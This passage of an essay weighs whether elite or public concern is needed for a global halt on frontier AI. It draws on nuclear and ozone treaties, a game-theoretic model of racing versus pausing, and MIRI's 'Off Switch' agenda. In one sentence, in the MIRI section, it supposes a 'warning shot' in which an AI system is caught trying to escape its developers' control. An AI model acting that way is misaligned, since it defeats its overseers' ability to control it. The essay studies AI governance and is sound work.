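The main objection to these precedents is that governments gave up little in either treaty. Nixon gave up weapons that his own defence secretary was willing to lose. The laser protocol still lets armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if the lasers sometimes blind people by accident.

In a chapter excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, discusses why some bans succeed. When nobody has a weapon yet, governments may be unsure how useful it would be and may not want to risk an arms race over it. This describes blinding lasers but not frontier AI, which companies already sell and armed forces already want.

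Scharre also finds that complete bans have done better than complicated rules on how to use a weapon. He draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who thought "no gas" worked as a limit because it was simple, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much and where. A cap on training compute is closer to "some gas", because governments would have to agree on a number and then lower it as algorithms improved. "No superintelligence" is simpler, but governments would have to recognise a dangerous system before anyone had built it.

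The Biological Weapons Convention is also a weak precedent because it had no verification system and the Soviet Union secretly violated it, expanding its weapons programme after signing. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but it was 1992 before Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme. American leaders could tolerate a treaty without inspections partly because they thought the weapons mattered little. They would worry far more about a rival secretly training superintelligence, so they would want intrusive checks, which would give domestic opponents something else to object to.

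The two treaties therefore don't refute conditional necessity. They show that leaders can give up something of modest value without much help from the public, but MIRI's draft treaty would require them to give up far more.

### MIRI's off switch

MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) make a cautious version of the elite argument about AI in their research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They hope governments will then use it to halt frontier development, possibly for decades. They consider "broad buy-in from key decision makers" the hardest hurdle to building the switch.

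If that is right, advocates should spend much of their effort on officials, but it doesn't show that officials are enough. There may be other problems besides the hardest one, and Barnett and Scher also recommend explaining the risks to the public. Their claim is also limited to building the switch and doesn't cover using it.

This distinction may make the elite route more plausible. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agenda argues that governments could start work on the switch without agreeing that a halt is necessary, because it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology. A mildly worried leader might accept that. However, the switch would require governments to track advanced chips and monitor data centres. Companies would understand what the equipment was for, so some of the opposition to a halt would probably begin before a halt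 was proposed.

Barnett and Scher cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances as cases of coordination against a dangerous technology, but acknowledge that comparable cases often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits. They expect AI to be extremely useful, economically and militarily, before development has to stop. They want a treaty, but their caveat is much the same as the objection that past treaties required little sacrifice.

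They also think a "warning shot", such as a small disaster or an AI system caught trying to escape its developers' control, might produce the will for a halt. They note that evidence which convinces some people leaves others unmoved, so they want to know what would persuade particular decision makers. A visible disaster would presumably frighten voters too, so if a treaty followed, it would be hard to tell whether leaders could have agreed to it without a worried public.

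### A model in which self-interested states pause

Leaders may be convinced that AI is dangerous but refuse to stop developing it because they expect a rival to carry on. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* to argue that stopping can still be in a state's interest. Their preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

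In the model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. Four quantities determine which choice is better for them:

- the capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when the loser is as well off as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything;
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against the value of winning safely, so C = 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good;
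- technological uncertainty, σ, is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence, and a higher σ makes a lead or a burst of speed less decisive.

If the race ends without a catastrophe, the winning state gets 1 and the losing state gets 1 − W. In a catastrophe, both get −C. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. States are tempted to race because racing against a paused rival improves their chance of winning.

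Suppose that the rival pauses. Let r be the risk from racing, here 0.15, and let q be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. Roussel and colleagues show that the state should pause too if

C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1

For two equally matched states (q = 0.5), with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6 if the rival pauses. A second formula gives a threshold of about 8.9 if the rival races, because a state that pauses alone will probably lose everything. Between these two values, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause.

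The model has four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. The ranges in the table follow from their formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| World | What the states do | Example | Range of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal states | Below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | Equal states | 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal states | Above 8.9 |
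| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice | 1.4 to 3.6 |

Other assumptions change these figures considerably. If W falls to 0.7 or σ rises to 0.2, the threshold for a mutual pause between equals drops from 1.6 to about 0.8. If leaders think racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, the threshold rises to about 2.9. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, but the leaders who would have to pause may estimate the risk quite differently.

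The model is a useful reply to the claim that self-interest always forces states to race. It is much weaker evidence that elite concern is enough, because it treats each state as a single person. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out domestic politics, including the American election cycle, which can favour short-term decisions. They also assume that both states see a catastrophe as equally harmful, whereas in practice one government may be much more worried than the other.

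The payoffs leave out the profits that companies lose during a pause, which means that the opposition, O, in the earlier model of a leader's choice is zero. Pausing is also more attractive than it would be in reality, because one of the two states still gets superintelligence in the end, with no risk. A leader would find it harder to defend a ban that might last for decades with no superintelligence at the end.

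### From opinion polls to the cost that governments perceive

Roussel and colleagues then argue that C, as governments perceive it, is rising. They cite the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a statement later that spring in which researchers and company heads compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. They also cite American polls, including one from 2023 in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. They concede that such worry doesn't automatically become policy, but think in this case expert warnings "triggered rapid political action". Their examples are President Biden's executive order on AI safety in October 2023, the Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries the next month, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up.

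The polls give this argument little support. A single poll shows only the level of concern at one time, and polls with different questions can't be combined to show a trend. They also don't measure C, the harm from catastrophe relative to the value of winning, because an American who fears extinction may be just as afraid of China winning. As AI systems improve, leaders may come to see both the danger and the winner's advantage as larger. The second change could cancel the first, and Roussel and colleagues reach their conclusion by holding the other variables fixed.

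The political record is better evidence because it concerns governments, but it is also consistent with a low C. The executive order required developers to share safety test results, the declaration was not binding, and the institutes study and test AI systems. None of these measures stopped a training run, and a slightly worried government could have adopted all of them. Donald Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

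## The argument that public concern is required

The measures that governments took in 2023 cost AI companies very little. Someone who thinks public concern is necessary would have expected this. On this view, worried leaders can adopt cheap measures on their own but need voters behind them for expensive ones. The argument runs:

1. A serious limit on AI would impose large costs on organised interests, such as AI companies, their investors and armed forces.
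2. Organised interests usually get their way on issues that most voters ignore.
3. Only salient public concern can outweigh those interests.
4. A serious limit therefore needs salient public concern, both to be adopted and to survive.

The argument concludes that public concern is necessary for agreements that impose costly limits, not for every agreement. Few people would deny that a treaty like MIRI's draft would be expensive, and there is good evidence that businesses do well politically when voters aren't paying attention. The claim that only public concern can overcome industry opposition is harder to defend, because an industry can split or a government's own security officials can turn against it.

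### Quiet politics

In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper sums up his research by writing that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". The chapter is from his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, which is about hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of the target's managers. People can lose their jobs in takeovers, but voters rarely pay attention to the rules that govern them. Culpepper compared France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which treat takeovers very differently. In each country, the managers of large firms got the rules they wanted, often against substantial political opposition.

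*Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, explains how they did it. Managers know far more than politicians about how companies work, so legislators and journalists tend to defer to them. They also have skilled lobbyists and seats on the working groups that draft rules. A politician could learn enough to challenge them, but doing so would take a lot of work and win her few votes. Culpepper thinks that lobbying capacity and deference matter more than campaign donations.

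A Dutch committee on corporate governance shows how this works. A former chief executive chaired it in 1997, and its members included representatives of listed companies, pension funds and the stock exchange, but no one from the unions. It made forty recommendations for a voluntary code, which Dutch companies mostly ignored. Scholars of finance treat this as a failure of self-regulation, but it was a success for the managers, who kept their defences against takeovers.

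Once voters care about an issue, politicians can gain by taking it up and reporters have a reason to learn the details. Culpepper's main example is executive pay. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) describes the Swiss case. The airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, and the public learned how much the managers of failing companies earned. Campaigners collected the 100,000 signatures needed for a popular vote on "fat-cat salaries". Business opposed the proposal, but 67.9% of voters approved it in 2013.

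A cap on training compute looks like a quiet issue. Officials would have to decide how to count the arithmetic in a training run and which chips to track, and many of the people who best understand these questions work for the companies the cap would restrain. A working group full of those companies' engineers could recommend a threshold just above the compute planned for the next training run, and hardly any voters would notice.

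However, business can win even when a fight attracts wide public attention. Morgan and Ibsen report that Swiss companies helped to defeat a popular proposal on inheritance tax by warning that investors would leave the country. German banks won looser European capital requirements by persuading other firms and unions that the rules would make it harder for small companies to borrow. British businesses tried much the same tactic in the Brexit referendum, but their opponents dismissed it as "Project Fear". AI companies would probably warn that a cap would send jobs abroad or let China win, and it is hard to predict whether voters would believe them.

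Culpepper's evidence, mostly from the mid-2000s, is also about domestic company law. Armed forces and foreign governments would have interests in an AI treaty too, and voters who pay attention might side with them.

### The hydrogen bomb

In the autumn of 1949, American scientists tried to stop their government from building a hydrogen bomb, and almost nobody outside it knew about the debate. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and some scientists and officials wanted to respond with a crash programme to build the new weapon, which would be hundreds of times more powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, consulted its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer.

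The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the hydrogen bomb within five years. None of the eight members present endorsed such an effort. Six wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally, because it "might become a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite all countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought this could work without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test.

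McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to two presidents, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the committee's advice on technical matters had almost always been decisive. The five commissioners sided with the committee against the bomb, three to two. But the bomb's supporters lobbied harder. They included Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, the physicist Edward Teller, and Brien McMahon, the senator who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. Rabi later regretted that the advisers had left the lobbying to the other side.

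The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed forces, told President Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. In a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950, Truman asked his secretaries of state and defence and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission whether the Russians could build it. They nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman promised to continue the work only "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is achieved". According to Bundy, neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative to building the bomb.

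This was mainly a failure of the expert elite. Truman and his secretary of state, Dean Acheson, feared the Soviet Union more than the bomb, so the case does not show what happens when the decision-making elite is alarmed and the public is not.

Some of the bomb's opponents wanted to involve the public. The advisers asked the government to declassify enough to state publicly what the weapon would do and that the United States did not wish to build it. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that all five commissioners called for public discussion, whatever their view of the bomb. James Conant, the president of Harvard and the firmest opponent among the advisers, thought that whether the decision would last depended on how the country saw the moral issue. But the physicist Hans Bethe, who refused to work on the bomb, feared that a public controversy would push the Soviet Union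 into a race. Leo Szilard, another opponent, thought Americans were not yet ready to judge.

The secret got out anyway on 1 November, when Senator Edwin Johnson argued on television that scientists were too keen to reveal secrets and mentioned, as an example, that they were working on a "superbomb". The Washington Post reported this on 18 November. Truman then barred officials and advising scientists from discussing the subject in public, so the people who could best explain the case against the bomb had no part in the debate that followed.

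Wellerstein (2021), in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*, argues that this publicity probably pushed Truman towards building the bomb. Truman told the commission's chairman that people were so excited that he had no real alternative. Wellerstein describes the public and Congress as extremely favourable to the bomb, though he cites no poll. Bundy puts more weight on secrecy. In his account, the Joint Chiefs had persuaded Truman by 19 January, and Truman hurried to decide before public discussion could force his decision. The two accounts are compatible if Truman expected a public debate to make restraint even harder.

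A full public debate that winter would probably not have stopped the bomb. The communists had just won the Chinese civil war, and Americans who feared the Soviet Union had an obvious reason to want a bigger weapon. In the earlier model of a leader's choice, P (the public's concern) may well have been negative. But a debate might have brought Fermi and Rabi's idea to Truman's attention. Bundy thinks the idea was close to a workable ban on hydrogen bomb tests, and he found no sign that anyone had asked the two physicists to develop it. In early 1952, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, realised that such a ban had to come before the first test. He followed the secrecy rules and argued for this in private, taking it as far as Acheson, but the United States went ahead with the test that November.

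### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 revived the idea of a ban that countries could check from a distance. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. By then, hydrogen bombs had given people a more personal reason to worry. In March 1954, an American test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of its crew later died, and more than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

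In a 1957 Gallup poll, 63% of Americans wanted to stop hydrogen bomb tests if all other countries did the same. Parents learned that strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, was getting into milk and children's bones. Scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected baby teeth to measure it. In November 1961, tens of thousands of women demonstrated in about 60 American cities.

The three governments had already stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks, although people were still afraid of fallout. Public concern may have helped start this pause, but it could not sustain it once one side wanted to test again.

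In June 1963, John F. Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow, and on 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The treaty still needed Senate approval, and early letters to Congress reportedly ran about 15 to 1 against it. Kennedy made the case for it on television and spoke of children with cancer in their bones. The White House also worked with a citizens' committee that the magazine editor Norman Cousins had helped organise. The committee bought advertisements and recruited scientists, clergy and business leaders. By September, polls put support at about 80%. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed.

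Both sides can cite the test ban. Years of public worry about fallout had made it a political issue, and Kennedy evidently thought he needed public support to get the treaty ratified. But he negotiated and signed it before mobilising voters to support it. A leader who can do that does not need to wait for public alarm, though the public's existing dislike of fallout presumably helped.

Several other things had changed by 1963. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who faced no competitive election. Kennedy also hoped to hinder China's nuclear programme. A complete ban had stalled because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. A ban on tests in the open air avoided that dispute.

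The treaty also restricted the armed forces fairly little. Both superpowers could still test underground, and Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs that the United States would do so vigorously. It carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The two governments had stopped the part of testing that frightened parents and kept most of what their militaries wanted. An AI agreement could do the same if, for example, it banned the products that worried voters but did not restrict training runs.

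### Protest in the 1980s and the INF Treaty

In December 1979, NATO decided to place new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, starting in 1983, and offered to negotiate over similar Soviet missiles in the meantime. Around 250,000 people protested in Bonn in October 1981, and as many as a million gathered in New York in June 1982. The American movement was campaigning for a "freeze" on both superpowers' arsenals, which neither government ever adopted.

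Santese (2023), in *The SDI*, cites a Gallup poll from June 1981 in which 47% of Americans thought a nuclear confrontation with the Soviet Union was likely within ten years, and 72% favoured a US-Soviet agreement to build no more nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan, who had taken office that January, wanted to build up American forces before he negotiated. In November 1981, he nonetheless offered to cancel new American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range ones. Santese thinks Reagan's administration knew that the Soviet government would refuse this "zero option" and wanted the Soviets to take the blame.

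By spring 1982, the White House was worried enough about the American movement to set up a group of officials from several departments to counter it. The group wanted Reagan to show that he shared people's fear of nuclear war. On 9 May, he proposed the START talks on long-range weapons. Polls suggested that nearly half of Americans thought he had done too little to reduce the risk of war. Members of Congress facing elections that autumn were introducing their own arms-control resolutions, and allied governments wanted him to look willing to negotiate. Santese concludes that this pressure in some ways forced him to announce his proposal before he had finished his arms build-up.

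This is good evidence that protest hastened the offer of talks. It is weaker evidence that protest made Reagan want an agreement, because the White House group was trying to stop worried people from becoming activists, and talks can do that even if they produce no agreement.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty came much later. The American missiles arrived in Europe in November 1983 despite the protests, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. A year later, Reagan won re-election with 59% of the vote against an opponent who supported a freeze. Negotiations resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power. In February 1987, Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles had to wait for limits on American missile defence. He and Reagan signed the treaty that December, and the two countries then destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

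*Peace Community Is Now a Force* (1987), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, gives much of the credit to the peace movement, which had some 6,000 local groups in the United States. Its main evidence is that the House of Representatives voted for five arms-control measures in 1986, when many people thought the movement was finished. It argues that members would hardly have voted to bind a popular president unless their constituents wanted it. It concedes that Reagan could plausibly also have been influenced by concern for his place in history, the need to recover from the Iran-Contra scandal (over secret arms sales to Iran), and a moderate chief of staff.

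Gorbachev's change of policy explains the timing better than protest does, since the largest demonstrations took place four to six years earlier. Supporters of the NATO decision also argue that the Soviet Union would not have given up its missiles if the protesters had kept the American ones out. But the treaty was essentially the zero option, which Reagan had proposed partly to answer European protesters. Protest may therefore have helped produce an offer that a later Soviet leader unexpectedly accepted.

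### Knopf's study of protest and arms talks

Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms control during the Cold War. He studied when the United States was willing to enter talks on strategic arms, which are mainly long-range nuclear weapons. He combined case studies with a multivariate statistical analysis, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. He looked for a pattern across the whole period because anyone who studies a single treaty can find a reason to credit or dismiss the protesters.

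Knopf presents this as a correction to earlier research. Many scholars had treated domestic politics as a constraint that explains why cooperation fails, or had assumed that the public only reacts to leaders. He thinks activists can also change what a government wants. In Putnam's theory, constituents mostly determine which agreements a negotiator can get ratified. If Knopf is right, constituents can also help decide whether she enters negotiations.

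The Stanford study *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U.S. nuclear arms control policy*, which covers some of the same protests, suggests that besides creating electoral pressure, a movement can split elites and so change which coalition wins in Congress. It may therefore succeed without persuading the president. The study also found that how movements gained influence, and how much, differed from case to case, so what worked on Kennedy might not have worked on Reagan.

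These results have limits. People protest more when international tension is high, and tension may also push presidents towards talks, so a statistical model has to separate the effect of protest from the effect of tension. The results also rest on only a modest number of Cold War decisions to enter strategic arms talks, all by one country. A minority can produce a large protest, so the results are weak evidence of how worried most Americans were.

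Knopf finds that protest contributes to governments entering talks, but this does not show that talks require protest. Lyndon Johnson, for example, was already seeking talks on missile limits with the Soviet Union in early 1967, more than a year before the protests against interceptor sites near American cities. Talks can also take years to produce a treaty, as did those on intermediate-range missiles, which began in 1981 and led to a treaty in 1987.

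### Ozone and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a closer parallel to limits on AI companies than nuclear treaties are, because it restricted a private industry, while nuclear treaties mainly restrict governments. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The press covered the warning heavily, and many Americans stopped buying aerosols. By some estimates, sales fell by more than half before the government acted. In 1975, the manufacturer S. C. Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned them in most aerosols.

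American consumers could act on this worry without waiting for a treaty by buying a roll-on deodorant instead of a spray. They also gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, which made later regulation cheaper. By the time diplomats were negotiating the protocol, the United States had already given up most CFC sprays and wanted other countries to do the same.

However, public concern faded after the aerosol ban, and CFC use in refrigeration, foam and electronics grew again in the early 1980s. In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. The report revived public interest, but researchers firmly established that CFCs were the cause only after states had signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The protocol required states to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and the US Senate approved it unanimously.

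Officials and companies had their own reasons to support the Montreal Protocol. An environmental group had sued the US government to make it regulate CFCs, so American producers risked national rules that would not bind their European competitors. Du Pont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. The US government estimated that the benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would far exceed the costs. Public concern was weaker in Britain and France, whose governments resisted strict limits for much of the negotiation but eventually signed.

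Montreal therefore counts against the claim that only salient public concern can outweigh organised interests. Part of the industry changed sides, partly because it expected regulation anyway, though the earlier consumer revolt had helped create that expectation. Montreal was also an easier case than AI because CFCs brought in only about 2% of Du Pont's revenue, and the company could hope to sell the replacements. A company whose whole business is frontier AI has no such substitute for the models that a treaty would forbid.

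The three treaties also bear on the claim that public concern keeps an agreement alive. Most people soon stopped thinking about the test ban, but it lasted for decades because the armed forces could tolerate it. The Montreal Protocol became stricter as companies found substitutes. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it, and no demonstrations came close to the scale of those in the early 1980s. A frightened public might have made both governments try harder to save it. An agreement seems able to survive without much public attention if those it restricts have adapted to it, but AI companies under a long-term ban would have good reason to keep fighting it.

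### Public campaigns on AI

Holly Elmore, an American who campaigns for an indefinite global pause on frontier AI, argued for public campaigns in 2023. She thought people worried about AI had put nearly all their effort into an "inside game" of technical research, advice to officials and jobs at AI companies, and had neglected the "outside game" of protests, petitions and open letters. Groups such as PauseAI, founded the same year, have since adopted these outside methods.

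Part of her argument is close to Culpepper's. Legislators who hear from their constituents have more power against the industry's lobbyists, so they can pass stronger laws. If safety advocates avoid publicity, voters will still hear about AI, but mostly from companies and from politicians with other aims. She also argues against waiting, because people will find it harder to accept a pause once they depend on AI in their daily lives.

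Elmore also expects campaigns to help those who work inside the system. She previously worked on animal welfare, where one organisation may cooperate with a meat producer while another campaigns against it. The producer then has more reason to make concessions to the moderate group. Similarly, an AI company under public attack might welcome independent safety testers whom it would otherwise keep out. She favours the word "pause" because voters can understand it without following technical debates, and because it puts the burden on companies to show their systems are safe.

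Some critics reply that the public already agrees, since American polls in 2023 showed clear majorities for developing AI slowly. They argue that further persuasion might add little, and that advocates could instead go directly to policymakers or try to reduce the industry's opposition to new laws. Supporters of public campaigns answer that campaigning and lobbying reinforce each other, since a senator may take a call about AI more seriously if she can also see people protesting about it.

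Separating opinion from salience makes the disagreement clearer. In the earlier model, a leader accepts an agreement when L + sP ≥ O. If her own concern (L) is 6, the opposition (O) is 9, public concern (P) is 5 and its salience (s) is 0.2, the left side is 7 and she refuses. If campaigners make people more worried, raising P to 7, the left side rises only to 7.4 and she still refuses. If they instead raise salience to 0.6 with P still at 5, the left side reaches 9 and she accepts.

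The critics are therefore right that there may be little point in persuading people who already agree. But that is an argument only against campaigns to change minds, and Elmore mostly wants to get people to act on what they already think. The same numbers support the critics' alternative. If advocates focus on the leader and raise L from 6 to 8, the total is again 9, with salience still at 0.2. Lowering the industry's opposition from 9 to 7 would work too. The model cannot show which of these is easiest, and the answer may differ between a prime minister with a secure majority and a president who needs 67 senators.

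The test ban suggests that a favourable poll does little by itself to secure a treaty. Most Americans supported an international halt to hydrogen bomb tests in 1957, six years before the treaty. By the summer of 1963, Kennedy's difficulty was that most of the people writing to their senators opposed it.

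## When public alarm fails to produce an agreement or gets in its way

Critics of public campaigns argue that a worried public may not be enough to get an agreement, and that public worry can make one less likely. These claims are easy to confuse, but the second is much harder to prove. One treaty that failed despite public worry is enough to prove the first, while proving the second also requires estimating what governments would have done if voters had ignored the subject.

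### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American offer at the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that might threaten world security, and the United States would eventually give up its atomic bombs, which no other country yet had.

The plan had plenty of fear behind it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a widespread belief in 1945 and 1946 that any major war would be atomic and would kill millions. Scientists who had worked on the bomb lobbied for international control. After a catastrophic war, officials and voters were open to ideas they would normally have dismissed as naive.

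People who feared the bomb did not necessarily want to give up control of it. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, although 90% thought the United States could not keep the secret for long. The next month, 67% wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17% supported international control through the UN Security Council.

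Public alarm gave some of the officials who backed negotiations a reason to hold talks but much less reason to reach an agreement. They backed negotiations because the idea was popular. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, they calculated that holding talks would be enough to satisfy the public, and that they could blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed.

The order of the steps in Baruch's plan was a serious obstacle. The Soviet Union would have to accept a survey of its resources at the start, while the United States could go on making bombs for most of the process. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only its secrets about research and raw materials to bargain with, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. The Soviet counterproposal was just as lopsided, since it required the destruction of all atomic bombs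 within three months and left each country to punish its own violators. Verification was also a problem, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them which Soviet sites to attack. In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb and did not appear to fear an arms race. Most American policymakers weren't very afraid of one either, because they expected to stay ahead. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested its first in August 1949. Scientists who expected a Soviet bomb sooner than he did couldn't argue their case freely inside the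 government because of secrecy rules.

The failure of the Baruch Plan shows that fear among the public and scientists is not enough to produce an agreement. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when leaders are frightened too, because in 1946 the US and Soviet governments feared each other more than they feared an arms race.

### The nuclear freeze

In 1980, the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Supporters in western Massachusetts put this "freeze" on the ballot that November, and it won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Ronald Reagan, who wanted more nuclear weapons, won the presidency on the same day. Maar reports in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that 30 of the 33 Massachusetts communities that voted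 for Reagan also voted for the freeze.

In 1982, about a third of the American electorate could vote on a nuclear freeze in state and local referendums. It won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. Across five polls the next year, an average of 72% favoured a freeze and 20% opposed it. But some of this support was shallow. In a Newsweek poll of March 1982, 60% favoured a freeze, but 43% had not heard of the campaign for one.

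Congress was less enthusiastic. The House of Representatives rejected an immediate freeze by two votes in 1982, then passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* (1983) described the resolution as non-binding and "largely symbolic". Reagan's supporters had added a condition that any freeze would end unless arms reductions followed within a set time. Only 34 of the 100 senators supported the freeze, according to the newspaper report *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* (Papers Past, 1983), and a treaty would have needed almost twice as many. Reagan, who would have had to negotiate the treaty, opposed a freeze altogether.

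The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost the presidential election by a wide margin. According to Maar, the issue did not decide the election because politicians had used the freeze to win votes and then watered it down in Congress, and because Reagan had found ways to reassure people who feared nuclear war. In April 1982, he told people protesting against nuclear war "I'm with you", and one of his aides recommended adopting the movement's language to win over some of its supporters. In March 1983, he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop missile defences. By the election, a voter who feared nuclear war could believe that Reagan was dealing with it.

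Wittner thinks the movement achieved far more than this suggests. He argues that by the early 1990s the two countries had stopped testing and deploying nuclear weapons and had cut their arsenals, partly because the movement had influenced Mikhail Gorbachev and put pressure on Reagan. But these steps, like the INF Treaty, depended heavily on Gorbachev, and the end of the Cold War gave both governments other reasons to take them. Within months the campaigners had changed what Reagan said, but they never got him to negotiate a freeze.

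### The 1999 test-ban vote

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty had allowed. Bill Clinton signed it that September. In June 1999, a poll by a Democratic firm and a Republican firm found that 82% of Americans wanted the Senate to approve the treaty. On 13 October, 48 senators voted for it and 51 against, leaving it 19 votes short.

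Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had held up the treaty for two years. Democrats demanded a vote, and the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly agreed to one after opponents had quietly gathered more than the 34 votes needed to block it. This left the White House less than two weeks to win over senators. Once it was clear the treaty would fail, Clinton and many senators from both parties asked to postpone the vote, but a group of Republicans refused. The treaty's opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might need to test its own ageing warheads. Only four Republicans voted in favour.

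The Senate easily approved the 1963 test ban, which was about as popular by the time of its vote as the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that the Senate rejected in 1999. By 1999, there was no fallout in children's milk, and the United States had not tested a weapon since 1992. Few voters were likely to punish a senator over a ban on something their country had already stopped doing. Kennedy had also spent the summer of 1963 building support in both parties, while Clinton had a few days to persuade a Republican majority that had recently tried to remove him from office.

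The 1999 vote is good evidence that favourable public opinion is not enough. It provides little evidence about whether a highly salient issue would have been enough, because the test ban was not a prominent concern for most Americans.

### Public opinion as a brake

The historian Lawrence Freedman thinks an aroused public is "as likely to serve as a brake on disarmament progress as an accelerator". Perkovich and Acton (2010) quote him in *The Role of the Public* when discussing how countries might abolish nuclear weapons. They argue that in a country with competing parties, the opposition can always find some way inspections or enforcement should have been stricter, and can accuse the government of neglecting national security. They think this happened in the 1999 debate.

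Perkovich and Acton also see a problem with persuading several publics at once. An argument that convinces one country's voters that they will be safer may convince another government that it will lose power. An American president might promote an AI treaty at home by promising that it would preserve America's lead, but Chinese officials would read the same speech. Perkovich and Acton take seriously a suggestion by the physicist Zia Mian that advocates should add moral and legal arguments, which do not favour one country over another. But they expect security arguments to matter more in the end.

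Freedman's remark is a judgement, and neither he nor Perkovich and Acton measure how often the brake operates. Perkovich and Acton are mostly discussing the last steps towards abolishing nuclear weapons, when each country would give up its final means of retaliation. They think governments can make more modest reductions without much public attention. But opponents may arouse the public anyway, and supporters will then need public backing of their own.

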